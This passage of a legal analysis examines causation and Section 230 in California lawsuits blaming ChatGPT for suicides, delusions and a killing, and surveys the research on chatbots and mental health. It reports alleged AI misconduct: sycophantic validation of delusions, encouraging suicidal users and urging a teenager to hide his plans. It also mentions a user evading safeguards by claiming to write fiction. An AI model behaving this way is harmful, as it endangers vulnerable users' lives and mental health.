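The families have to show that their account is more likely true than not. In medical cases, California's appellate courts have refused to compensate families for a lost chance of survival of 50% or less. If Schulman applied the same rule, a claim based only on the failure to alert Adam's parents would fail if an alert would have given him a 40% chance of surviving, but could succeed if the chance was 60%. Nobody can calculate such a figure for one teenager, so the jury would have to rely on psychiatrists' opinions and on what Adam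 wrote.

### Suicide as a superseding cause

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, a later event that cuts off an earlier wrongdoer's liability. They reasoned that someone who understands what he is doing and chooses to die has made an independent decision. California's leading case is Tate v. Canonica (1960), in which a family alleged that the defendants had deliberately threatened and humiliated a man until he killed himself.

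Under Tate, a careless defendant is not liable for a suicide if the victim understood the act and had the power to control it, but can be liable if its carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. In 2009 a federal appeals court applied this rule to a 14-year-old Californian who died by suicide after his vice principal threatened to punish him for leaving school to join a protest. The judges found no uncontrollable impulse, citing evidence such as the note he left.

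OpenAI could make the same argument about Adam and Zane Shamblin, who discussed their plans at length. To prove cause in fact, their families stress signs that the two were undecided. Adam wanted someone to find evidence of his plan and stop him, and Shamblin kept sending farewells without acting. These signs suggest that different replies might have saved them, but they also suggest that neither was acting on an impulse he couldn't control. A psychiatrist might testify that a person can waver for hours and still lose control at the end, though a jury may find that hard to accept.

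Tate makes it easier for families to recover when the wrong was intentional. A defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress is liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the defendant didn't intend the death and the victim could have stopped himself. As with the assisted-suicide statute, the families lack evidence of intent, so this exception probably won't help them unless discovery turns up much more.

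The families have a better chance of defeating the superseding-cause defense if OpenAI had a duty to prevent the suicides. In Meier v. Ross General Hospital (1968), a hospital had admitted a man after a suicide attempt, and he killed himself there. The California Supreme Court held that the hospital's duty covered foreseeable self-inflicted injury, whether or not the patient acted voluntarily. It would make little sense to require someone to guard against an act and then excuse them because it occurred. But a hospital has custody of its patients, and the families have trouble showing that OpenAI had a comparable relationship with its users. If Schulman rejects that duty, the families also lose their best answer to the defense.

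The families can still argue that the deaths were foreseeable. California courts generally don't treat a later act as superseding when the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Weirum, the radio contest case, follows this reasoning, and OpenAI's written instructions for conversations with suicidal users suggest that it foresaw the risk. The families can also distinguish Tate, which dealt with defendants who had caused a man distress. It is odd to call a death an independent event when the alleged wrong is encouraging the person to die.

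This seems the better reading of how responsibility works in such a case, but Tate is a published appellate decision, so Schulman must follow it unless he can distinguish it. A higher court would have more freedom. At the time of Tate, any carelessness by an injured person completely barred a negligence claim, a rule California has since abandoned.

Even if the suicide was a superseding cause, it would end liability only for the death and its consequences. A family might still claim for harm ChatGPT caused before the death, such as a worsening illness. Allan Brooks doesn't face this defense because he is alive and isn't claiming for any self-inflicted injury.

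In First County Bank's case, the intervening act is the killing of Suzanne Adams by her son. A third person's crime can also be a superseding cause, but generally not if the defendant should have foreseen that kind of crime. The bank can point out that OpenAI admitted, three months before the killing, that its withdrawn update had fueled anger. OpenAI can reply that anger is common and very few angry people kill a parent.

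### When misuse ends a claim and when it only reduces damages

OpenAI says that Adam misused ChatGPT by evading its safeguards. Under California product liability law, misuse defeats a claim only if the maker proves that it was too extraordinary to be reasonably foreseeable. Foreseeable misuse can at most reduce the damages, and Adam's pretense of writing fiction was probably foreseeable.

California reduces an injured person's damages in proportion to their own fault. The state's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they carelessly cause, except so far as the injured person "willfully or by want of ordinary care" brought the injury on themselves. In 1975 the state's Supreme Court interpreted this as requiring a proportional reduction, so someone who was 90% at fault can still recover 10% of the damages. In 1978 the court extended this approach to strict product liability in Daly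 v. General Motors, a case about a driver who died after being thrown from his car, allegedly because of a defective door latch. There was evidence that he had been drinking and wasn't wearing a seat belt.

| What the court or jury finds | Likely effect on a claim for a death |
|---|---|
| The user's misuse was unforeseeable and was the only real cause | Ends a product claim |
| The user's misuse was foreseeable but careless | Reduces damages |
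| The user could control the act, and no exception to Tate applies | Ends a negligence claim |
| OpenAI had a duty to prevent the suicide | Removes the superseding-cause defense and probably any reduction for the suicide itself |
| A parent carelessly ignored clear warnings | Reduces that parent's damages |

Tate's effect on strict liability claims is less certain, because its rule concerns negligent and intentional wrongs. OpenAI will probably argue that a voluntary suicide breaks the chain of causation under any legal theory. The families can reply that Daly called for dividing responsibility when the product was defective and the victim had behaved dangerously.

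A jury would compare Adam's conduct with what a reasonably careful person of his age, intelligence and experience would have done. It would also have to decide how much to blame him, given that ChatGPT had allegedly damaged his judgment. If ChatGPT persuaded Adam to hide his plans, reducing his parents' damages because he hid them would let OpenAI benefit from the harm it is accused of causing.

### California's law on autonomous AI

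A California statute, Assembly Bill 316, removes one argument about causation. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* gives the effective date as January 1, 2026.

Without the statute, OpenAI might have argued that no employee chose the words Adam read, and that the model's unpredictable reply was an independent event, much like the act of a third person. The statute rules out this argument, and its definition of AI is broad enough to cover ChatGPT. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, the definition includes any machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs.

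The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The statute expressly lets defendants present other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, as the California Legislature made clear in amendments of September 2, 2025. OpenAI can still argue that Adam would have died anyway, that nobody could have predicted his death, or that others were partly to blame. The families still have to prove that ChatGPT's replies contributed to the harm.

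It is unclear whether the statute applies to deaths in 2025. It limits what a defendant may argue "in an action", so the plaintiffs can argue that it governs any trial held after it took effect. OpenAI could invoke the usual presumption against applying statutes to earlier conduct. The question may not matter much, because the known defenses in OpenAI's answer to the Raines don't include the one the statute bans.

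### What the research shows

In cases about drugs and chemicals, courts distinguish general causation, which means that something can cause a type of harm, from specific causation, which means that it did so in a particular person. The plaintiffs' experts will probably have to address both. The research so far supports the plaintiffs best on emotional dependence, less well on delusions, and least on suicide.

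**Dependence.** Researchers can study attachment to a chatbot in randomized trials, which are the best way to separate cause from coincidence. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of Meta's open model Llama to make it warmer or colder. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to have short conversations with versions ranging from very cold to very warm, every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

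On a 100-point scale, people who talked to the warmer versions were about six points sadder when conversations ended and felt about ten points more understood. Four weeks of use brought no measurable benefit to their psychological or social health. Because the trial assigned versions at random, the warmth very probably caused the extra attachment. That supports the plaintiffs' theory that human-like empathy can make people dependent. The trial offers weaker support for the plaintiffs' complaints about memory, since giving the model access to earlier chats didn't make it more appealing.

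*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o. The research team, which included OpenAI employees, asked 981 people to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers assigned people to text or voice and to different topics, and let them choose how long to talk, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more.

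The trial also had no group that didn't use a chatbot. Its participants averaged about five minutes a day on ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged 28, whereas Adam and Brooks allegedly spent hours a day on it.

It would be unethical to run a trial testing whether a chatbot can make people psychotic, so the evidence comes from patients. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. It first told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but later told her that she was "at the edge of something", and she was in a psychiatric hospital within hours.

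The four psychiatrists read her chats and concluded that ChatGPT had helped form the delusion. She was also taking a prescription stimulant and described herself as prone to magical thinking. The delusion returned three months later, after she had lost more sleep, stopped her antipsychotic medication and gone back on the stimulant. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and this time the chatbot did little to encourage her. A psychiatrist outside the case told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause.

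Other case reports have similar complications. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but it attributes the episode to drugs or another substance. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot's replies suggested to her that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at the hospital with a fever and a racing heart after a week of cold symptoms and no sleep, so doctors also had to look for a physical illness.

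For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They identified 28 whose chatbot use had, in the reviewers' judgment, made psychosis worse. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and to set off new symptoms in only three who had previously been healthy. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study of Danish psychiatric records that found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their mental illness. It also found 32 who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example for company or to learn about their illness.

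Both counts are probably too low, because doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots. They also depend on doctors' notes about what was happening, and neither study can show what would have happened without the chatbot. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases date from after GPT-4o's release, which covers only about 57% of the search period. The plaintiffs will cite that, but many more people were using chatbots by then, and ChatGPT was documented in only 15 of the 28 cases.

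Reports from users and families describe more severe disruption. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. They judged that 102 described delusions, and that a chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of those. Most of the reported harms began between April and September 2025, soon after OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory and released its sycophantic update. However, people who write to such a group already believe that a chatbot harmed them, and the researchers present the accounts as an early warning, not as evidence that chatbots caused the harm.

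Two studies of long conversations offer a possible mechanism. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues used another AI model to classify 391,562 messages from 19 users, mostly in chats with GPT-4o, and checked a sample by hand. Conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. But the researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, so they could not compare these users with people who talked just as much and stayed well.

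*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modeled how a user and a chatbot influence each other. It found that the strongest force sustaining delusional content was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier statements, ahead of its tendency to mirror the user. The plaintiffs, however, rely heavily on sycophancy. If consistency caused most of the harm, training GPT-4o to flatter people less might not have been enough to protect Brooks, and OpenAI could argue that the plaintiffs have blamed the wrong feature. The plaintiffs could respond that sycophancy produced the first false statement and that the model then stayed consistent with it. *DelusionEval* (2026) found that newer chatbots still show some of the same behaviors in tests.

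The evidence is thinnest for suicide. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. These figures don't measure how often dangerous replies lead anyone to act. Only four of the 185 accounts in Morrin and colleagues' study described a suicide.

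Surveys cover more people but can't establish whether chatbot use or mental health problems came first. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a survey of 3,466 American teenagers in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure depends on what the teenagers remembered and how they interpreted it. The same review cites a study that followed young people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of American adults, found that those with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had about 1.7 times the odds of using AI for mental health support. Heavy users may therefore be at higher risk even if chatbots do them no harm.

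*AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, a small audit at a Nigerian clinic, reports that three patients had worse suicidal thoughts after chatbot conversations in which they felt rejected or dismissed. Three cases prove very little, but OpenAI could cite them to argue that ending a conversation abruptly may also do harm.

In a review of the psychosis research, *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose a provisional mechanism in which a user's vulnerability and heavy use interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. Another review, *The Parallel Consultation*, concludes that current evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That is a fair description of the published studies, but a jury has to decide only whether ChatGPT more likely than not caused the harm.

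### Which experts a jury will hear

In Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California (2012), a small dental implant company claimed lost profits of up to about $1 billion. Its expert reached the figure by assuming the company would have become one of the industry's leaders. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude this testimony. It held that judges must exclude expert opinions that rest on unreliable material, don't follow from the material the expert relies on, or are speculative, but may not exclude an opinion merely because another expert's seems more persuasive.

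The families' cases could end before trial if the judge excludes their experts on general causation, as happened in Onglyza Product Cases (2023), which concerned a diabetes drug. Like the OpenAI cases, it was a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, and the appeal went to the First Appellate District, which will also review the OpenAI cases. The plaintiffs' only expert on general causation relied mainly on one large randomized trial, which had found more hospital admissions for heart failure among people taking the drug. The trial judge excluded his opinion, partly because of how he had treated other studies that didn't find the link. All the cases then ended without a trial, and the appellate court upheld the result.

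OpenAI could ask Schulman to decide general causation early in the same way. The plaintiffs have no randomized trial on suicide or delusions. They can answer that a chatbot, unlike a pill, works through words that everyone can read, and that no one needs an epidemiologist to explain that urging a suicidal person to hide his plans is dangerous. This answer is persuasive for the messages to Adam and to Zane Shamblin, but much less so for the theory that a flattering chatbot can make a healthy person delusional.

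Another California decision is more encouraging for plaintiffs. In Cooper v. Takeda (2015), an appellate court restored a $6.5 million verdict for a man who developed bladder cancer after taking a diabetes drug. The trial judge had struck his expert's opinion because the expert hadn't adequately ruled out other causes. The appellate court held that an expert need not rule out a possible cause when there is no substantial evidence that it caused the disease. Psychiatrists who testify for the families will have to deal seriously with documented alternatives, such as earlier suicidal thoughts or lost sleep, but they won't have to rule out every conceivable cause.

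The expert in Cooper could also rely on studies in which the drug more than doubled the risk. Suppose 10 in 1,000 people normally develop a disease and 25 in 1,000 do so after taking a drug. If the drug accounts for the whole difference, it caused 15 of those 25 cases, or 60%, so each of the 25 is more likely than not due to the drug.

The available figures on chatbots are well short of that. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people and found at least moderate depressive symptoms in 32.0% of daily AI users and 25.9% of everyone else. Even if AI use caused that entire difference, it would account for only about one in five of the depressed daily users. The researchers say their results fit equally well with depression leading people to use AI more. An average doesn't rule out a strong effect on a few people, but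 the plaintiffs would have to prove that effect from their individual histories.

### What complete chat logs can prove

Because the studies leave so much open, much of the evidence will have to come from the chat logs. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports that doctors also hope to learn from them. Both sides need complete logs, since excerpts can make a gradual decline look sudden or hide the help a chatbot offered. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk tends to build over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point. How much a log can prove depends heavily on the user's history.

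| User's history | What a complete log can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier suicidal thoughts | How the user's messages changed, and whether a reply discouraged him from seeking help | Whether he would have lived if the replies had been safer |
| Diagnosed psychotic illness | Whether he or ChatGPT first raised a false belief, and who developed it | Whether a relapse had already begun for other reasons |
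| No known illness | When ordinary use turned into delusion | Whether he had an undetected vulnerability |

For a user with earlier suicidal thoughts, the most useful evidence is a moment when he was about to do something that might have protected him and ChatGPT talked him out of it. Adam's message about leaving evidence for his family is the clearest example in these cases. A different reply might have preserved a specific chance of rescue, so his parents don't have to prove that ChatGPT gave him the idea of suicide. They would still need evidence from outside the chat log, and their own testimony about how often they entered his room and what they would have done may matter as much as anything he typed.

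A log also records only what someone chose to write. If OpenAI is right that Adam had sought help from other people and looked for information about suicide elsewhere, the jury will need to know what he found. His messages may have grown darker because of ChatGPT's influence, because of events at home or school, or because he became more willing to confide in it.

The man who sued in July 2026 has bipolar disorder, which can include psychotic episodes. He alleges that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, which drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. On that account, ChatGPT did not create his illness, so he has to show that it made the episode worse, for instance by comparing it with earlier ones. His claim will look weak if those episodes were as severe, and stronger if he had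 never attempted suicide before.

His history does give him some advantages. He can compare this episode with earlier ones, which most of the other plaintiffs can't do, and his doctors may have kept detailed notes. He may also find it easier to satisfy Tate, because psychosis can plausibly leave someone unable to control an impulse, but he would still have to link that loss of control to ChatGPT. The log will record whether he was taking his medication only if he mentioned it. OpenAI will bring up cases like that of Pierre and colleagues' patient, who relapsed with little encouragement from her chatbot.

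Users with no known psychiatric history may still have one, because often nobody asked. This matters because these users seem to offer the plaintiffs their strongest evidence. In Morrin and colleagues' study, 54.7% of people writing about themselves reported a psychiatric diagnosis, while relatives, whose form didn't ask about diagnoses, mentioned one in only 8.9% of their accounts. At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, but 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication at some point, so a first psychotic episode may not be a patient's first psychiatric problem.

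The complaint over Mathias Habib's death alleges that ChatGPT's conversations with the 15-year-old persuaded him that someone of his character was bound to suffer. His father told KQED that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a flourishing life, came up 32 times in three sessions. On the back of one of Mathias's paintings, someone had written "the flourishing mind suffers". If Mathias wrote this after ChatGPT introduced the idea, it would be good evidence that the conversations influenced his thinking, but a jury would need much more to conclude that they caused his death.

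Allan Brooks's best evidence is his own history. He had allegedly used ChatGPT for years without trouble before the three weeks in which he became delusional. He was in his late forties, well past the age at which schizophrenia usually begins, though delusional disorder often starts in middle age. If the log shows that ChatGPT repeatedly reassured him when he expressed doubt, it will be hard to argue that he would have contacted the National Security Agency anyway. OpenAI will want to know how he was sleeping, whether he was using drugs, and what else was happening in his life that month. The experts will need his medical records and interviews with people who knew him to answer those questions.

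## Does Section 230 protect the maker of a chatbot?

A family that proved a defect, a duty and causation would still lose if Section 230 covered its claims. Section 230 is a federal law that overrides conflicting state law, so California could not take the defense away. OpenAI listed it among its defenses in its answer to the Raines' complaint, but doesn't appear to have asked any judge to apply it to ChatGPT's output. The defense will probably fail where the harm came from text the model composed.

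### The wording and the three-part test

The Congressional Research Service describes Section 230 as federal immunity for publishing another person's content online. Under subsection (c)(1), a court may not treat a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of" the information. If someone posts a libel on Facebook, that person is the content provider, so the victim can't sue Facebook for publishing it.

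Courts in the western states apply a three-part test from Barnes v. Yahoo (2009), a federal appeals case about fake profiles of a woman that her former boyfriend had posted on Yahoo. Under the test, a defendant is immune if it provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from another content provider. California's appellate courts use much the same test. OpenAI needs all three elements, so the families suing it have to defeat only one.

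ChatGPT easily meets the first element, because millions of people use it by connecting to OpenAI's servers. Whether it meets the second depends on the claim. A Yahoo executive had assured Barnes that the company would take the profiles down. The court rejected her claim for negligent undertaking because removing posts is a publisher's job, but it let her sue over the assurance as a broken promise. OpenAI could cite the first holding against Michael Lines, who also alleges negligent undertaking, but Barnes's case differs because she was complaining about another person's posts.

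The third element is the hard one for OpenAI, because it would have to show that the words ChatGPT composed came from someone else.

### The case for immunity

OpenAI has a reasonable initial argument based on the statute's definitions. Section 230 protects providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or that can reorganize or translate it. Digesting or translating a text produces new wording, so Congress apparently expected protected services to do more than copy.

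A language model learns from text that other people wrote, and ChatGPT usually replies to what a user types. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) summarizes the scholar Arias's argument that all of a generative system's content comes from third parties, so its maker is not the speaker. In a commentary on the Raine case, the law firm Houston Harbaugh describes a related argument that ChatGPT works like a search engine or a summary of existing material.

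Courts have protected companies whose automated tools changed how other people's information looked or what it seemed to mean. In 2016 a federal appeals court granted Google immunity after a search result joined fragments about two unrelated lawsuits, making it look as if a man had been involved in a child indecency case. In 2019 another court protected Google after its maps displayed dishonest locksmiths' false locations as pins. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) adds Ryan v. X (2024), in which a federal judge in California held that a platform did not lose its immunity by using generative AI to moderate posts.

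The argument for Section 230 protection is stronger when the user contributed much of the harmful material. For example, the man who allegedly stalked Jane Doe supplied the accusations in his reports about her and sent the reports out himself. Jess Miers, a law professor, told Reason that it is hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately gets around them. OpenAI makes a similar argument about Adam Raine, whose parents deny that he misused ChatGPT.

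### Why composed text is different

No third party wrote ChatGPT's messages to Adam Raine or Zane Shamblin, whereas Google's misleading search result consisted of other people's words. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, by a lawyer for a plaintiff suing Google, argues that the "remix" theory should fail whenever a plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist before the chatbot produced it. Plaintiffs could usually prove this easily for messages about one user's private life.

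The words "in part" are a further problem for OpenAI. In Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), the court that later decided Barnes considered a website that required people to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children before they could search for a room. The court held that the site had no immunity for the answers, because it had helped develop them by requiring users to answer allegedly discriminatory questions, but that it was immune for what users wrote in an open comments box. The court said that a service helps develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Writing the harmful sentence would almost certainly meet that standard, though correcting a user's spelling would not.

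A user's prompts therefore don't give OpenAI immunity. The same information can have two providers, so a company can lose immunity without being the full author. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* argues that AI search tools are neither mere distributors nor full authors. That description may be fair, but a company that fits it can still lose immunity.

In Liapes v. Facebook (2023), a woman alleged that Facebook's advertising tools kept insurance ads from women and older people. California's First Appellate District, which will also review the coordinated OpenAI cases, followed Roommates.com and refused immunity at the demurrer stage because Facebook had allegedly helped develop the unlawful targeting. Another court denied immunity to LiveRamp, which allegedly sold dossiers on individuals, because it was partly responsible for creating them, according to *A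 Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026).

OpenAI has a better argument when ChatGPT closely repeats a source. If discovery showed that a passage about suicide came almost word for word from a website, the company could seek immunity for that passage. It would still have to answer for what ChatGPT wrote around it, including any encouragement.

The best-known judicial comment on the question came in February 2023, during oral argument in Gonzalez v. Google. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that an AI system that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content, and so isn't protected. The remark isn't binding, because he made it while questioning a lawyer about recommendation algorithms, and the Supreme Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* cites the remark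 and reports that many legal experts see chatbot output as the company's own speech. Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute as a congressman, also thinks it doesn't protect chatbot makers, though his opinion decades later doesn't bind courts either.

### Claims about design and warnings

The families can also attack the second element by arguing that they are suing OpenAI as a designer, not as a publisher. Their main precedent is Lemmon v. Snap (2021). Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed, and many users allegedly believed that the app would reward them for going over 100 mph. Three young men died when their car hit a tree at about 113 mph, shortly after one of them opened the filter. A federal appeals court let their parents sue for negligent design because Snap had created the filter itself and could have made it safer without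 changing anything its users posted.

Failure-to-warn claims can fall outside Section 230 for a similar reason. In 2016 the same court, applying California law, let a woman sue a modeling website that allegedly knew two men were using it to find rape victims. The site could have warned her without removing any posts. OpenAI could likewise have warned parents about long conversations without editing any content.

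Calling a claim a design claim doesn't avoid Section 230 when the harm comes from other users. Goldman's *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* describes an October 2025 decision in which a Delaware court rejected claims over material that a predator had created, whether the plaintiff called them design defect, negligence or failure to warn. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over scam apps in Google's store on the same ground, with leave to amend. These decisions help OpenAI less than they help social media companies, since no other user wrote ChatGPT's replies.

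In the federal social media litigation, the companies argued that Section 230 and the First Amendment defeated the whole complaint. Judge Gonzalez Rogers considered each feature separately in *Order granting and denying in part*. She let claims over missing age checks and parental controls proceed, but held that Section 230 barred a claim that the platforms should have limited session length by default, because a limit would restrict the publication of users' posts. Her reasoning doesn't carry over to ChatGPT, where a session limit would mostly restrict text that OpenAI's own model generates.

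Section 230 was also a main defense in the California state cases, Judge Kuhl recalled in *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024), but it did not stop the negligence claim. Jones (2026) reports in *Jury Verdicts Against Meta, Google Tee up Fight Over Tech Liability Shield* that plaintiffs have since won more than $381 million in damages by targeting design decisions, in verdicts against Meta in New Mexico and against Meta and Google in California. Meta argues that this theory circumvents Section 230 and expects to win on appeal. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* points out that even if Meta won, the defense would be weaker for a language model, because the model itself generates the disputed text.

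### The scam-ad rulings of 2026

The closest recent rulings concern advertisements. On March 24, 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in San Francisco decided two cases about investment scams on Facebook. In Bouck v. Meta, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had used generative AI to write some of the false text. Seeborg refused to grant Meta immunity at that stage. The scammers had inspired the wording, he wrote, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". In Suddeth v. Meta, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread ads the scammers had made themselves, and he dismissed the case under Section 230.

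*Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) offers one reading of Bouck, in which the statute doesn't cover new material from a model but may cover material it repeats verbatim. Most of the messages in the OpenAI complaints would be unprotected under that reading. OpenAI's contribution was, if anything, larger than Meta's, because Meta's tool elaborated on a message that scammers wanted to send, while ChatGPT allegedly told Allan Brooks something he could not have known to be true or false.

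| Decision | What the company's system did | Result under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Forrest v. Meta (federal court, California, 2024) | Changed the appearance of scam ads | No immunity at the pleading stage |
| Anderson v. TikTok (federal appeals court, 2024) | Recommended a dangerous video to a child | No immunity |
| Ryan v. X (federal court, California, 2024) | Moderated users' posts with AI | Immunity |
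| Patterson v. Meta (New York appellate court, 2025) | Recommended other people's content | Immunity |
| Bouck v. Meta (federal court, California, 2026) | Generated text and images for scam ads | No immunity at the pleading stage |
| Suddeth v. Meta (federal court, California, 2026) | Spread scam ads | Immunity |

Courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers recommendation algorithms, as Anderson and Patterson show, but that dispute matters less for a chatbot that generates its own replies. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI on a motion to dismiss. But other courts don't have to follow Bouck, and an appeals court may never affirm it, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes.

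Bouck could matter most in the suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, because Seeborg is the judge there too, as Courthouse News reported in April. If OpenAI raises Section 230, it will have to explain why his reasoning in Bouck doesn't apply. Two other parts of the ruling could help the estate. Seeborg let the negligence claim proceed without a special relationship because Meta had allegedly done more than fail to act. He also rejected Meta's argument that it knew nothing about the ads because software had reviewed them. Lawyers for the families could use that reasoning to argue that OpenAI should answer for what its classifier detected, although Goldman criticizes Seeborg's treatment of when a machine "knows" something as superficial.

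Seeborg still dismissed Bouck in June, under a federal statute that bars certain state-law suits over false statements connected with securities. The plaintiffs had overcome Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta helped write the false statements, and that same argument brought their claims within the securities statute. Another federal judge in California followed Seeborg's ruling in two similar cases in July.

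That statute does not concern suicide or delusions, but the families face a comparable risk. If they prove that ChatGPT's words are OpenAI's own, their suits could look like suits about speech.

### What the AI companies have argued

Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) reported in mid-October that nobody had yet invoked Section 230 in the chatbot cases. Character.AI had relied on the First Amendment in its motion to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit. A commentator interviewed by Fortune (2025) took the omission as a sign that companies doubt the defense is valid for chatbots.

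OpenAI included Section 230 among the defenses in its November answer to the Raines' complaint. Companies usually list every defense they might want later in an answer, so this shows little about how much OpenAI expects from the argument. Law360's summary of OpenAI's motion in one of the Florida State University shooting cases does not mention Section 230. A May 2026 National Law Review article predicted that AI companies would raise the defense in the coordinated cases and called it highly unlikely to succeed. Judge Schulman does not appear to have ruled on it.

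Google also chose not to use the defense in a defamation suit that Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, filed in Delaware in October 2025. He lists 22 false statements by the company's AI tools between August and October of that year, including that he had committed sexual assault and had a criminal record. He had earlier brought and dropped a similar case against Meta, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

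On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss in Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Google had argued that Starbuck failed to plead publication to other people, actual malice (knowing that a statement was false, or recklessly disregarding whether it was) and damages. Adams found his allegations sufficient under both Delaware and Tennessee law. She did not mention Section 230 in her opinion. Google assumed for the motion that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on whether such a claim is viable.

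It is therefore wrong to cite Starbuck as a ruling that Section 230 doesn't cover chatbots. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), recorded six days after the decision, law professor Eugene Volokh discussed why the statute offers no protection, but his comments aren't part of the ruling. Google's silence on Section 230 is weak evidence that it doubts the defense, since it may have preferred to argue first that the complaint was insufficient.

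Adams also applied a very low standard, asking only whether Starbuck's account was possible. For now, she accepted a chatbot's statement that it had given 2,843,917 users false information about him, but Starbuck will need better evidence at trial.

OpenAI won a defamation case, Walters v. OpenAI, without Section 230 immunity. A Georgia court granted it summary judgment in May 2025, relying partly on warnings that ChatGPT's output could be wrong. Most of the families, however, are not complaining about factual errors.

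A suit against Elon Musk's xAI could test the question more clearly. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in a California federal court in March 2026, alleging that the Grok chatbot had turned photos of them into sexual abuse material (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*). xAI could point to the people who supplied the photos and prompts, but Grok allegedly generated the images.

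### Proposals to exclude generative AI

Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, introduced in 2023, would have excluded generative AI from Section 230's protection. It did not pass before that Congress ended in January 2025, and no law passed since then appears to exclude generative AI.

OpenAI could argue that Congress would not need an exclusion if Section 230 already left chatbots unprotected. The argument is weak because lawmakers often propose bills to confirm what they think is already the law, and courts give little weight to bills that fail.

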